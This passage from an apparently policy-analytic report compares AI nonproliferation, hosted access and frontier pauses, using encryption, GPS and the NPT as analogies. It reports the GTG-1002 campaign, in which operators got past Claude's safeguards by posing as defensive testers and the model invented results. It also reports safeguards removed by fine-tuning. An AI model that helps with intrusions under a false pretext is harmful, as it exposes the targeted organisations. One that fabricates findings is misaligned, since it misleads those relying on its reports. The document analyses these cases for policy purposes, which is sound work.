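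Determined foreigners could get strong encryption despite the US export controls. The encryption program PGP spread over the internet from 1991. Its supporters also printed the source code as a book, which the rules allowed them to export, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages to rebuild the program. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute the failure of the controls to academic publication, open-source software and pressure from industry. The government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000.

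The controls still affected people who relied on their browser's built-in encryption. Weak export versions stayed in use for years, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many websites fall back on them, even for American visitors. A control can therefore make other people less safe even when it fails to stop the people it targets.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that open-weight models resemble encryption more than centrifuges, because anyone can copy them immediately. This is true of weights that are already public. But a good programmer could write strong encryption from a published paper, whereas reproducing a frontier model takes an expensive training run. A government therefore has a better chance of controlling a model before its weights are published than it had of controlling encryption. The open-weight model Kimi K3 is also much harder to run than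 the encryption program PGP.

### GPS and the systems built to replace it

The United States developed the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its armed forces and let civilians use a less accurate signal. It stopped degrading that signal in May 2000 but kept the ability to deny service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of denial drove Europe to build Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

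Countries built their own satellite navigation systems partly because they feared being denied access to GPS, but they had other motives too. The Soviet Union had started GLONASS as a military system during the Cold War, and European governments wanted their own space industry. Even so, Europe went ahead with Galileo after the GPS signal had improved, despite its alliance with the United States, so better service evidently did not make up for the lack of guaranteed access.

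American control of satellite navigation still lasted a long time. Galileo offered its first services in December 2016, more than 16 years after the United States improved the civilian signal. By contrast, foreign customers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 could download an open model almost immediately, although not an equally capable one. Woodward and Rogoyski add that assurances about AI are even less credible than those about GPS, because private companies own the models and have obligations to shareholders and creditors.

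### The same questions for each technology

| Technology | Is it physical? | Does it get cheaper? | Can people use it without possessing it? | What do states without it receive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and energy | Yes, mainly uranium and plutonium | Slowly | Partly, if a supplier provides reactor fuel and takes it back | Civilian technology and a promise of disarmament talks |
| Encryption | No | Copies cost almost nothing | No, users need the program | Weaker products, until the controls ended |
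| Satellite navigation | The satellites are, but the signal is not | Receivers do, but a full network stays expensive | Yes | A free service with no guarantee |
| AI chips | Yes | Yes, for a given amount of computation | Yes, by renting them | Whatever the exporting states license |
| Model weights | No | Yes, for a given ability | Yes, through hosted access | Access on the developer's terms, or the weights if it publishes them |

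Iran's Bushehr power station is an example of partly separating nuclear electricity from uranium enrichment. It runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, so Iran can get electricity from it without enriching the fuel itself. Iran still built its own enrichment plants, partly because it did not want to depend on foreign suppliers.

Many AI proposals borrow from the NPT because chips, like nuclear material, are physical, but Toner's objection about falling costs applies to chips. A model on its developer's servers is more like GPS, since foreigners can use it but the owner can switch it off. Once the developer publishes the weights, the model is more like encryption.

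### A nonproliferation treaty for AI

Belfield sets out the most detailed AI version of the bargain, a "Secure Chips Agreement". Members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that had accepted international safeguards. An International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA would write the safeguards, check compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. To receive the chips, a government would have to regulate frontier training at home and track its own chips.

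The leverage comes from the chips' short useful life. A country could stockpile them, but its stock would be out of date after a few years. The agreement would also need only a few suppliers to take part: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would not affect ordinary computing, because fewer than one in 400,000 chips are advanced AI chips.

Belfield does not expect quick results. The IAEA opened in 1957 with rules that covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and did not agree on its model for inspections until the early 1970s. The AI agency would probably start among American allies, without China, because of rivalry and fears of espionage. That would leave out the country that publishes the most capable open models. The agreement's leverage would also shrink if China began exporting good AI chips of its own.

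Other proposals start with the United States and China. Gomes describes a 2025 plan by Robinson for a "Grand Bargain" under the United Nations, which calls for immediate talks between the two countries and a first version of an AI agency by 2028. The United States already has a bilateral bargain with the United Arab Emirates, which accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China and obtained a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. That deal exchanged access for restraint, but the restraint was at least as much about loyalty to the United States as about dangerous capabilities.

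### Whether the bargain would make the hierarchy permanent

Critics of the NPT say that it divides the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. Because of its 1967 cut-off date, no other country can ever qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026) reports that Iran's hardline Paydari Front cited this two-tier system when it called for withdrawal in October 2026. An AI treaty could create the same resentment. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else.

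Belfield acknowledges the objection, and his design partly answers it. Eligibility would depend on what a country does, not on when it first built the technology, so an excluded country could qualify later by accepting the safeguards. The leading AI countries would have to follow the same safeguards at home, which is fairer than the NPT's inspections. Belfield also points out that export controls already exclude countries without giving them a clear way back in. The H200 licences of 2026 do little to change this, because Washington granted them at its own discretion.

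This reply deals with formal inequality, but chip suppliers would still have the most influence over what counts as safe. Gomes proposes that regional bodies, such as the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, verify compliance, and that several parties approve before anyone can remotely disable a chip. He warns that without these arrangements, poorer countries could use the system but not govern it. His plan would give them real power, but the United States would have to give up some of its unilateral control over chips, and its recent rules extend that control.

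An AI treaty would also need a counterpart to Article VI of the NPT, in which the nuclear powers promised to negotiate over their own arsenals. Even with that promise, the last treaty limiting American and Russian weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor. In May, NPT members failed for the third consecutive time to agree on a review of the treaty. *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (Jiji Press, 2026) attributes the failure to differences over disarmament, while *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes it to the dispute over Iran.

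The closest AI equivalent to Article VI of the NPT would be a promise by the United States and China to negotiate limits on their own frontier development. A strategy that replaces a pause with nonproliferation leaves out this promise, so it would have to compensate with more generous access. It could also avoid a permanent commitment. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, though they could have chosen a limited extension. Countries without frontier AI would keep more bargaining power under a treaty that expired unless they agreed to renew it.

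## Hosted access as a way to share benefits without sharing weights

Countries that agree not to build or copy dangerous AI will want something in return, and the simplest offer is access to the models over the internet. This service already exists, unlike the peaceful nuclear explosions that Article V of the NPT promised. Hundreds of millions of people use AI models whose weights stay with the provider.

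### What the provider controls

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this approach its name. It defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, meant to stop the user from doing harm with the system and from escaping the restrictions by modifying or rebuilding it.

People who have a model's weights can copy them as well as use them. Hosting lets people use the model without getting the weights. Shevlane argues that a developer can't get the same result by publishing only part of the information needed to run a model, and his example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive answers, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either couldn't run the chatbot or found replacement code online and had the full chatbot.

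A provider that keeps the weights can screen requests and answers, log what customers do, and limit how many requests each one makes. It can also decide who signs up and for what purpose. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, an early hosted model, by sorting proposed uses into those it considered safe, those it banned, and those it would judge case by case. If a capability proves dangerous, the provider can withdraw it from everyone or close a single account.

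A provider can host a model and still let outsiders alter or study it. Shevlane suggests that customers could request modifications, which the provider would vet and carry out. Safety researchers could send in a tool for analysing the model's internal workings, and the provider would run it and return the results.

Structured access would also be useful under a pause. Barnett and colleagues, who study how to halt dangerous AI work, list it among their measures against proliferation and find no technical obstacle to it. Its main technical weakness is distillation.

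### From public chat to selected defenders

Anthropic's Mythos models are the clearest current example of graduated access. When Project Glasswing began in April 2026, Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to launch partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

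In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how the company merged Glasswing in October with an older scheme for security professionals. The new programme has three levels above ordinary public access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the conditions for each level.

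| Level | Who can get it | What it adds | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone Anthropic serves | Code review, patching known flaws, finding flaws in one's own source code | No special review |
| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | A few days |
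| Red Team Access | Organisations that test defences by simulating attacks, but not individuals | Attacks on systems the customer has permission to test | A few weeks |
| Specialized Access | A small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight controls | The fewest restrictions | Anthropic together with the US government |

Anthropic tested the access levels with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out an attack in several stages. The model made five attempts at each challenge. With public access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and 34 succeeded.

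That last result, a 68% success rate, is practically the same as the 67.6% that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives for the model without safeguards. Red Team customers are still blocked from some actions, such as deploying ransomware. But for most attacks, safety at that level depends on whether Anthropic has approved the right customers.

The Hacker News (2026) likens OpenAI's Daybreak programme to Anthropic's scheme for security professionals. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. When OpenAI released the model in September, it said it would use Daybreak to expand access and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards.

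The same method is spreading to biology. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory, reports that biomedical organisations can apply for access to Anthropic's newest restricted model through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. On 30 November, Anthropic also opened Mythos 5.2 to verified American public-sector security teams on AWS GovCloud, an Amazon cloud service for US government work.

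### How well hosting contains misuse

GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group linked to the Chinese state, ran a spying campaign in 2025 that is the best-documented test of these controls. Anthropic detected the campaign in September and disclosed it in November. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators built software around Claude's coding agent, and Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. It looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted stolen data, while people stepped in at a few decision points. A small number of the intrusions succeeded.

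The operators got past the safeguards by falsely claiming to be doing defensive testing. Monitoring worked better, and Anthropic closed the accounts, but only after some break-ins had succeeded.

Late detection protects against some types of misuse better than others. A cyberespionage campaign needs continued access to the model, so closing the accounts can save the remaining targets. A would-be bioterrorist may need only a few good answers, which the provider cannot take back. Hosting therefore protects better against hacking than against dangerous biological advice, which the provider has to block before the model answers.

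Most of what outsiders know about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic. Woodward and Rogoyski caution that nobody has independently verified how successful the campaign was. Anthropic also caught this campaign, so the case can't be used to estimate how many others providers miss. Part of the protection came from the model exaggerating its findings and inventing results, which the operators had to check by hand. Attackers using a more reliable model would lose less time.

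Identity checks would make a repeat harder. An attacker would have to pose as a legitimate security team with a believable history, or take over a real team's account. A state could probably do either, but most petty criminals could not. The checks would also give the provider a name to pass to the police.

The risk grows with the number of approved customers. If, for illustration, a spy or criminal can use the account of one approved organisation in 1,000, the expected number of such accounts is 0.2 among 200 organisations and 200 among 200,000. Anthropic believes that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Having 200 such accounts is less dangerous than having 200 stolen copies of the weights, because the provider can close an account, though only if it notices the misuse.

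Detecting misuse depends on logs, so Anthropic's programme normally requires customers to let it retain data. For now, it exempts organisations that already had permission to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 without data retention. The exemption protects confidential work but leaves less evidence if someone takes over an exempt account. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control, while maintaining safeguards against misuse.

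All these controls matter only until attackers can download an equally capable open model, which in hacking may take just months.

### What selected defenders achieved

Defenders have used restricted models to find many software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

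By the end of July, partners had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. The partners' total comes from only 33 reports, and the partners classified their findings differently. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* says Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. This is a company's extrapolation about its own product, but even the reported total is large.

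Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it. In the spring, Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those. They found that 1,587 were real and rated 1,094 high or critical. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%).

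Anthropic points out that it was early in the usual 90-day repair period, so the share should have risen later. But some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. The security company VulnCheck calculates that passing on all the findings would take about 2.4 years at the pace of those first 60 or so days. It also criticises Anthropic for not publishing how it rated severity.

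Giving more people access to Mythos would mainly lengthen these projects' queue of reports. The projects need engineers to check the reports and write patches. Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in August. When it launched free scans for open-source projects in October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

Companies patch flaws faster when they repair their own code. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 flaws. At the time, the tool ran on Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, so much of the defensive benefit can come from models that a provider is willing to offer widely.

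### Hosted access compared with the alternatives

Besides hosted access, a government or company can share AI's benefits by offering computing power, on which the recipient runs or trains a model of its choice. It can also give a customer a copy of a closed model to run locally under contract, or publish the weights.

| | Hosted access | Computing power | Local copy under contract | Open weights |
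|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Fee for each use, no hardware | Chip time and skilled staff | Licence, servers and staff | Free download, but servers and staff |
| Privacy | Provider may see requests and answers | Depends on who controls the machines | Data can stay on site | Data can stay on site |
| Local languages | Changes the provider permits | Any change to a model the user may alter | Changes the contract permits | Any change |
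| Reliability | Provider or its government can stop it | Data centre's owner or government can stop it | Keeps running unless it needs a renewed key | Keeps running |
| Independence | Low | Moderate | Moderate, with no right to future versions | High for the current version |
| Control of misuse | Best | Can limit scale, but sees little of the content | Depends on the customer | Very little after release |

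Hosted access is usually the cheapest way to start. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic infrastructure for running open or licensed models costs a country from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The price of hosted access can also fall quickly. Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world's software, and Anthropic's mythology* reports that Mythos Preview would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the credits ran out. The newspaper suspected that Anthropic was using scarcity to justify a premium. By November, according to TrustList, Mythos 5.2 cost $8 and $40, which was 68% less than Mythos Preview and the same as its public counterpart, Fable 5.2.

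Privacy is harder to secure with hosted access because the records used to detect misuse can also reveal a customer's secrets. A foreign ministry that asks a hosted model to find flaws in its network may be showing those flaws to an American company. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research by Farrell and Newman, who found that states at the centre of a global network can monitor its traffic and cut others off.

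Open weights have the clearest advantage in adapting a model to a local language. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country can fine-tune an open model for its own language for less than $10 million. Providers can let customers fine-tune hosted models too, but this creates a security problem. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A provider that offers fine-tuning therefore has to check the training examples and test the altered model before a customer can use it.

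### Access in poorer countries

Most poorer countries have few alternatives to foreign servers. Gomes cites a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins that found public cloud regions (groups of data centres that rent computing power to anyone) in only 39 countries. Only 30 of those countries had regions with the processors AI needs. China and the United States together had 49 of these AI-capable regions, and the rest of the world had 52.

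These figures show where the chips are, not who uses them. A clinic in a country without a data centre can use a hosted model if it has an internet connection and can pay. The price of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index. Gomes replies that cheap hosted access replaces dependence on foreign hardware with dependence on foreign platforms, and still sends national data abroad.

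Access to the most restricted models is much narrower. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that a few unnamed Indian organisations joined Glasswing in June. Anthropic chose partners whose failure could harm very many people. This is a sensible way to distribute a scarce tool, but it favours big countries and the suppliers of widely used software over a small state's only power company.

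Several proposals aim to share access more widely. Shevlane suggests a central organisation that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who may use which capabilities. This would spare universities and small companies the expense of running their own service. Gomes supports subsidised access to monitored cloud services, which he expects would keep more activity open to audit than restrictions alone, though he ultimately prefers open weights with safeguards in the hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski want developers to give priority to allied countries' cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and emergency teams, and to preserve their access even when a government restricts everyone else's.

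Subsidies for hosted access would not have to be very large. Anthropic's $100 million in credits comes to up to $2 million for each of the roughly 50 original partners. At the November price of Mythos 5.2, $2 million buys 50 billion output tokens. Giving 100 countries that amount each would cost $200 million, about as much as one country might spend on its own infrastructure. The money would not pay for staff to install the patches, and poorer countries are likely to have too few staff who can do this.

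### Dependence on a provider's goodwill

The main objection to hosted access is that it makes users dependent on whoever can withdraw it. In June 2026, foreign customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of an American government order. Woodward and Rogoyski add that access could end for commercial reasons, because the leading developers rely heavily on investors' continued confidence.

Shevlane anticipates a related complaint, that structured access gives developers too much power. He replies that governments can regulate developers' decisions about access. He also argues that publishing a model does not distribute power in the way people assume, because each user gains the freedom to use the model but no say over how anyone else uses it, and people who are already powerful may gain the most.

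This is a good answer for citizens of the provider's own country, who can vote for the government that regulates it. It does little for a hospital in Nairobi, whose staff can't vote in American elections and don't have the freedom under hosted access that open weights would give them. The US government's role in approving customers for Specialized Access makes the imbalance explicit.

American companies have a reason not to abuse this position, since they earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. But the June order overrode Anthropic's commercial interests, so foreign governments cannot rely on such interests to prevent abuse.

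#### Guaranteed access

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that dependent countries negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy if access ends. An absolute guarantee of access would be dangerous, because the ability to stop service is the main security advantage of hosting. A better agreement would let the provider suspend a suspicious account immediately but require notice before a government cut off a whole country. This would still depend on trust, since a government that feared an imminent attack might break its promise to give notice. Similar doubts helped persuade Europe to build Galileo.

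#### Several suppliers

Customers could also use at least two providers. Using two American companies would protect a customer if one went bankrupt or had a technical failure, but a single US government order could cut off both. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore prefer suppliers in different countries, which in practice means one American and one Chinese, with an open-weight model in reserve.

Having more providers makes misuse harder to control, because a customer banned by one can go to another. Providers could share information about banned customers, as American agencies already recommend for distillers, but American and Chinese companies are unlikely to do this with each other soon. Having more providers also requires several companies in rival states to have comparable models, while nonproliferation is meant to keep the number of such companies small.

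#### Local hosting

A closed model running in the customer's own country would keep working if the connection to the provider failed. But each site that holds the weights is another place they could be stolen from. If 20 countries each hosted a copy and each site had a 2% chance of theft per year (again an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 33%. Encrypting the weights could reduce the risk, but if the decryption key expires regularly, the provider can cut the customer off by refusing to renew it.

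The GovCloud arrangement is a compromise between remote and local hosting. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes an Amazon manager who says that US citizens operate the infrastructure. Allied governments could similarly ask that their own citizens run the servers and keep the logs. This would improve privacy and make a sudden shutdown harder, but the provider would have to trust foreign staff with the machines that hold its weights.

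Storing an open-weight model as a reserve adds almost nothing to proliferation, since anyone can already download it. It is good enough for much routine defence, such as sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first. The country would need servers large enough to run the model and should regularly practise switching to it. Even the United States hedges in this way, through a June 2026 presidential memorandum that directs its national security agencies to use commercial or open-source models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

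However, a country that relies on an open model as a backup will want developers to keep publishing better ones. Each time a provider or its government withdraws hosted access without a convincing justification, more countries will have a reason to oppose limits on open weights.

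## Pauses and nonproliferation compared as rules to enforce

For each restriction described so far, someone would gain by breaking it, so governments would have to enforce it. The table compares five of these restrictions on the factors that determine how hard they are to enforce. A defector is a company, government or person that breaks a rule while others keep it.

| Rule | Who must comply | What an inspector can observe | Can a breach be reversed? | Does enforcement get harder each year? | Who bears the cost | What one defector can do |
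|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier pause | A few leading developers at first, then anyone able to catch up | Large data centres, but little small-scale research | Partly, if a government finds the project before the model spreads | Yes, unless research stops too | Developers, investors and people who would benefit from better models | Take the lead, or build the system that the pause was meant to prevent |
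| Chip controls | A few manufacturers, but many resellers and data centres | Shipments, buildings and customer records | Partly, since chips go out of date and governments can seize them | Yes for a fixed ability, less so for the frontier | Chip sellers and customers in restricted countries | Supply one cluster |
| Weight security | Every developer of a dangerous model | The defences, but often not the theft | No | Yes, as more developers build equivalent models | Developers and their staff | Give one buyer or state the whole model |
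| Open-weight limits | Every developer that could publish an equivalent model | The publication itself | No | Yes, for the same reason | Users who need independence, and defenders with no other source | Give the model to everyone |
| Licences for hosted access | Every provider of an equivalent model | Customer records and logs | Yes for future use, but not for answers already given | Yes, as open substitutes appear | Customers who lose access | Serve banned customers until someone stops it |

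### Few actors or many

A frontier pause could begin with a handful of companies, but each would have to give up a great deal. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the accord sets no penalties and does not address how fast the companies develop AI. The paper models three competing laboratories during a "takeoff period" of rapid AI progress. The period lasts 18 months, but a common rule would stretch it to 69. Those figures depend on the paper's assumptions, but a delay of that size would help explain why the six companies agreed to audits before agreeing to slow down.

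Each actor gives up less under nonproliferation rules than under a pause. Nvidia can still sell to most of the world under chip controls, and a company that secures its weights can keep improving its models. But nonproliferation rules become harder to enforce as the cost of matching a dangerous model falls, because they must cover more actors.

An actor can also obtain a capability in several ways, and blocking one leaves the others open. Commey represents this by adding the rates at which an actor might succeed by each route. Suppose a criminal group could obtain an equivalent model through theft at a rate of 0.2 per year, through distillation at 0.3 and through another developer's open release at 0.5 (invented figures). The total is 1, so the group waits 12 months on average. Perfect protection against theft would cut the total to 0.8 and lengthen the average wait to only 15 months, while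 stopping open releases would lengthen it to 24 months.

Like nonproliferation, a pause soon has to bind a growing number of companies and countries, because more of them can afford to exceed its limit each year. The exception is a pause that also restricts research, as MIRI's draft does.

### Detecting and reversing a breach

A breach of a pause is often easier to reverse than the publication or theft of model weights. Inspectors who find a secret training run early can still stop it, and even a finished model may exist in only one place.

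A pause could also fail if a government openly abandoned it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lets countries keep their AI chips, so they could resume development quickly. If they had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, giving other governments much longer to respond. The MIRI researchers chose the weaker arrangement so that people could keep using existing AI.

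Cheating is more tempting when others are slow to respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows that a longer delay lets a firm that breaks an agreement build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan examines the same problem between countries. Two countries pause with one of them six months behind, and the stock of chips doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have far more chips, even though the visible gap between the two countries would be the same as on the first day.

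Shorter warning times require more intensive monitoring, and at some point the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries paying for it. With the values Gan assumes, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 31.8 months, and if the cost doubles, the countries never agree. No evidence supports these particular values, so the periods are not forecasts. The direction of the effect is more credible, and it is a serious problem for a pause meant to last decades.

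The monitoring in this example is also quite weak. It needs only a 32% chance of catching a secret project in time, because it only has to make cheating a bad bet. Someone who thinks a single undetected project could cause human extinction would want a much higher chance, and would have to pay for stronger monitoring.

### A pause as a form of nonproliferation

A capability that nobody has developed cannot be stolen, distilled or published, so Barnett and colleagues count not training a model as one way to prevent its proliferation. Scher treats the two policies as successive defences against AI systems that can do AI research. Governments would first try to prevent anyone from building these systems, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data. If that failed, they would try to keep the models from spreading.

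A pause is much stronger than nonproliferation while it holds, because it does not depend on every later owner being honest and secure. But it works only for capabilities that don't exist yet. A pause that began today would leave Kimi K3 on thousands of hard drives and would not stop people from finding better ways to use it. The MIRI researchers argue that once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe when people merely run it, governments have to control running models as well as training them, which is much more intrusive. A late pause therefore needs nonproliferation to deal with everything built before it.

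### How a pause by the leaders can use up their lead

The argument that a pause prevents diffusion holds only if everyone capable of developing the next model stops. Suppose only the leading companies stop, for six months, while followers continue at full speed. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are four months behind the best closed ones on average. If the followers rely entirely on their own research, they catch up after four months and finish the pause two months ahead.

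If those followers also publish their weights, anybody can download the most capable model in the world, which for someone worried about terrorists is worse than no pause. The leaders' restraint would have delayed the frontier by four months, after which the most advanced developers would be ones over whom the leaders' governments have little control.

The result changes if the followers make much of their progress by copying the leaders, whether through distillation, theft or published methods. Leaders who stop work produce nothing new to copy, so the followers slow down as they approach. Gan assumes that copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, and derives the time the followers need to catch up:

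*T* = *L* × (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

Here *L* is the lead in months, and *u* is the ratio, at the start of the pause, of the followers' progress from copying to their progress from their own research. If half their progress comes from copying, *u* is 1, and a four-month lead lasts 4 × 2 × 0.693, or about 5.5 months. The next table applies the same assumptions to a six-month pause and measures leads in months of progress at the pre-pause speed.

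| Share of followers' progress that comes from copying | Time to catch up | Position after six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | Followers 2 months ahead |
| 50% | 5.5 months | Followers about a week ahead |
| 58% | 6 months | Level |
| 80% | 8 months | Leaders about two weeks ahead |
| 100% | Never | Leaders about four weeks ahead |

Leaders therefore stay ahead only if copying accounts for more than about 58% of the followers' progress. Even followers who only copy would close most of the gap in six months, though they could never overtake the leaders.

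Nobody has measured the real share. Gan infers a share between 58% and 94% from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a follower four to eight months behind would need about a year to catch a leader that had halted. The percentages are no more reliable than that judgement. A low share is possible, because Chinese developers have skilled researchers and publish methods of their own.

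The size of the lead is uncertain too. The Institute for Progress (IFP) puts Chinese and open-weight models about eight months behind, so leaders who paused for six months would still be two months ahead even if nobody else paused. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in hacking, which would leave the two sides roughly level on that ability. These figures describe open or Chinese models, and a leading American company that refused to join the pause would probably be much less than four months behind.

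Leaders could also slow down instead of stopping. If 80% of the followers' progress comes from copying, their own research moves them forward at a fifth of their old pace. In this simple model, leaders who worked at half speed would see a four-month lead shrink towards 1.5 months but would never lose it. If the followers copied nothing, they would eventually overtake leaders who slowed down permanently. Amodei's preference for limits on speed over a halt therefore makes most sense if his accusations about distillation are right.

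Nonproliferation can lengthen the time that leaders can pause before a follower catches up. In a fuller version of the model, in which AI speeds up research and the stock of chips grows, Gan starts with a follower that needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Halving the rate of copying, which represents better protection of methods and models, raises this to 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, which represents restrictions on chips, raises it to 13.5 months. The calculation leaves out the cost and feasibility of both measures. If there is little copying to prevent, better security would add almost nothing, and most of the added time would have to come from chip controls.

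### Machinery that serves both policies

All five plans that Barnett and colleagues compare require substantial control over computing power. An inventory of AI chips that helps a government catch smugglers would also show inspectors which buildings to visit during a pause.

A chip inventory has to include old chips. MIRI's draft treaty would locate existing chips because the danger depends on how many go unmonitored, even if they become a small share of the world's total. Every year of uncontrolled sales adds to that number, so a government cannot easily postpone this preparation.

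Securing model weights also helps enforce both a pause and nonproliferation. Scher notes that a project using AI for banned research would usually need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model, so denying it either one could be enough to stop it. Because a well-resourced state could probably steal the weights, the chip inventory matters more against governments than against criminal gangs.

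IFP combines these preparations in a single programme for the United States. It wants tighter chip controls, better records of where American chips are sold, action against distillation and common guidelines for protecting weights, partly to extend the American lead. It also wants the government to develop ways to verify what a data centre is doing. Metering a building's power use could help distinguish training models from running them, and an inspector could automatically repeat a small sample of the computations to check the owner's account of them.

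Verification tools would make a targeted agreement possible, such as one that limited automated AI research but left hospitals and businesses free to use AI. IFP warns that without them, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing, because governments might be able to verify only crude limits. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on this technology. Funding the work for a few years would be cheap compared with either policy, and would help even a government that had not chosen between them.

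Enforcing a pause overlaps only partly with enforcing nonproliferation. Chip controls depend on knowing who is using a chip, while a pause depends on knowing what the chip is doing. Barnett and colleagues list the idea of chips that could run models but not train them efficiently, though it still needs a lot of development. Such chips would suit a pause well because people could keep using current AI, but they would not stop a terrorist from running a downloaded model.

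The two policies can also obstruct each other. Export controls encourage Chinese companies to obtain chips secretly, but a pause treaty would require China to declare those chips to foreign inspectors. The United States might have to promise not to punish the buyers or confiscate the hardware. A government that wants to keep the option of a pause should therefore be careful how it enforces chip controls now, because it may later need the people it is investigating to disclose their chips.
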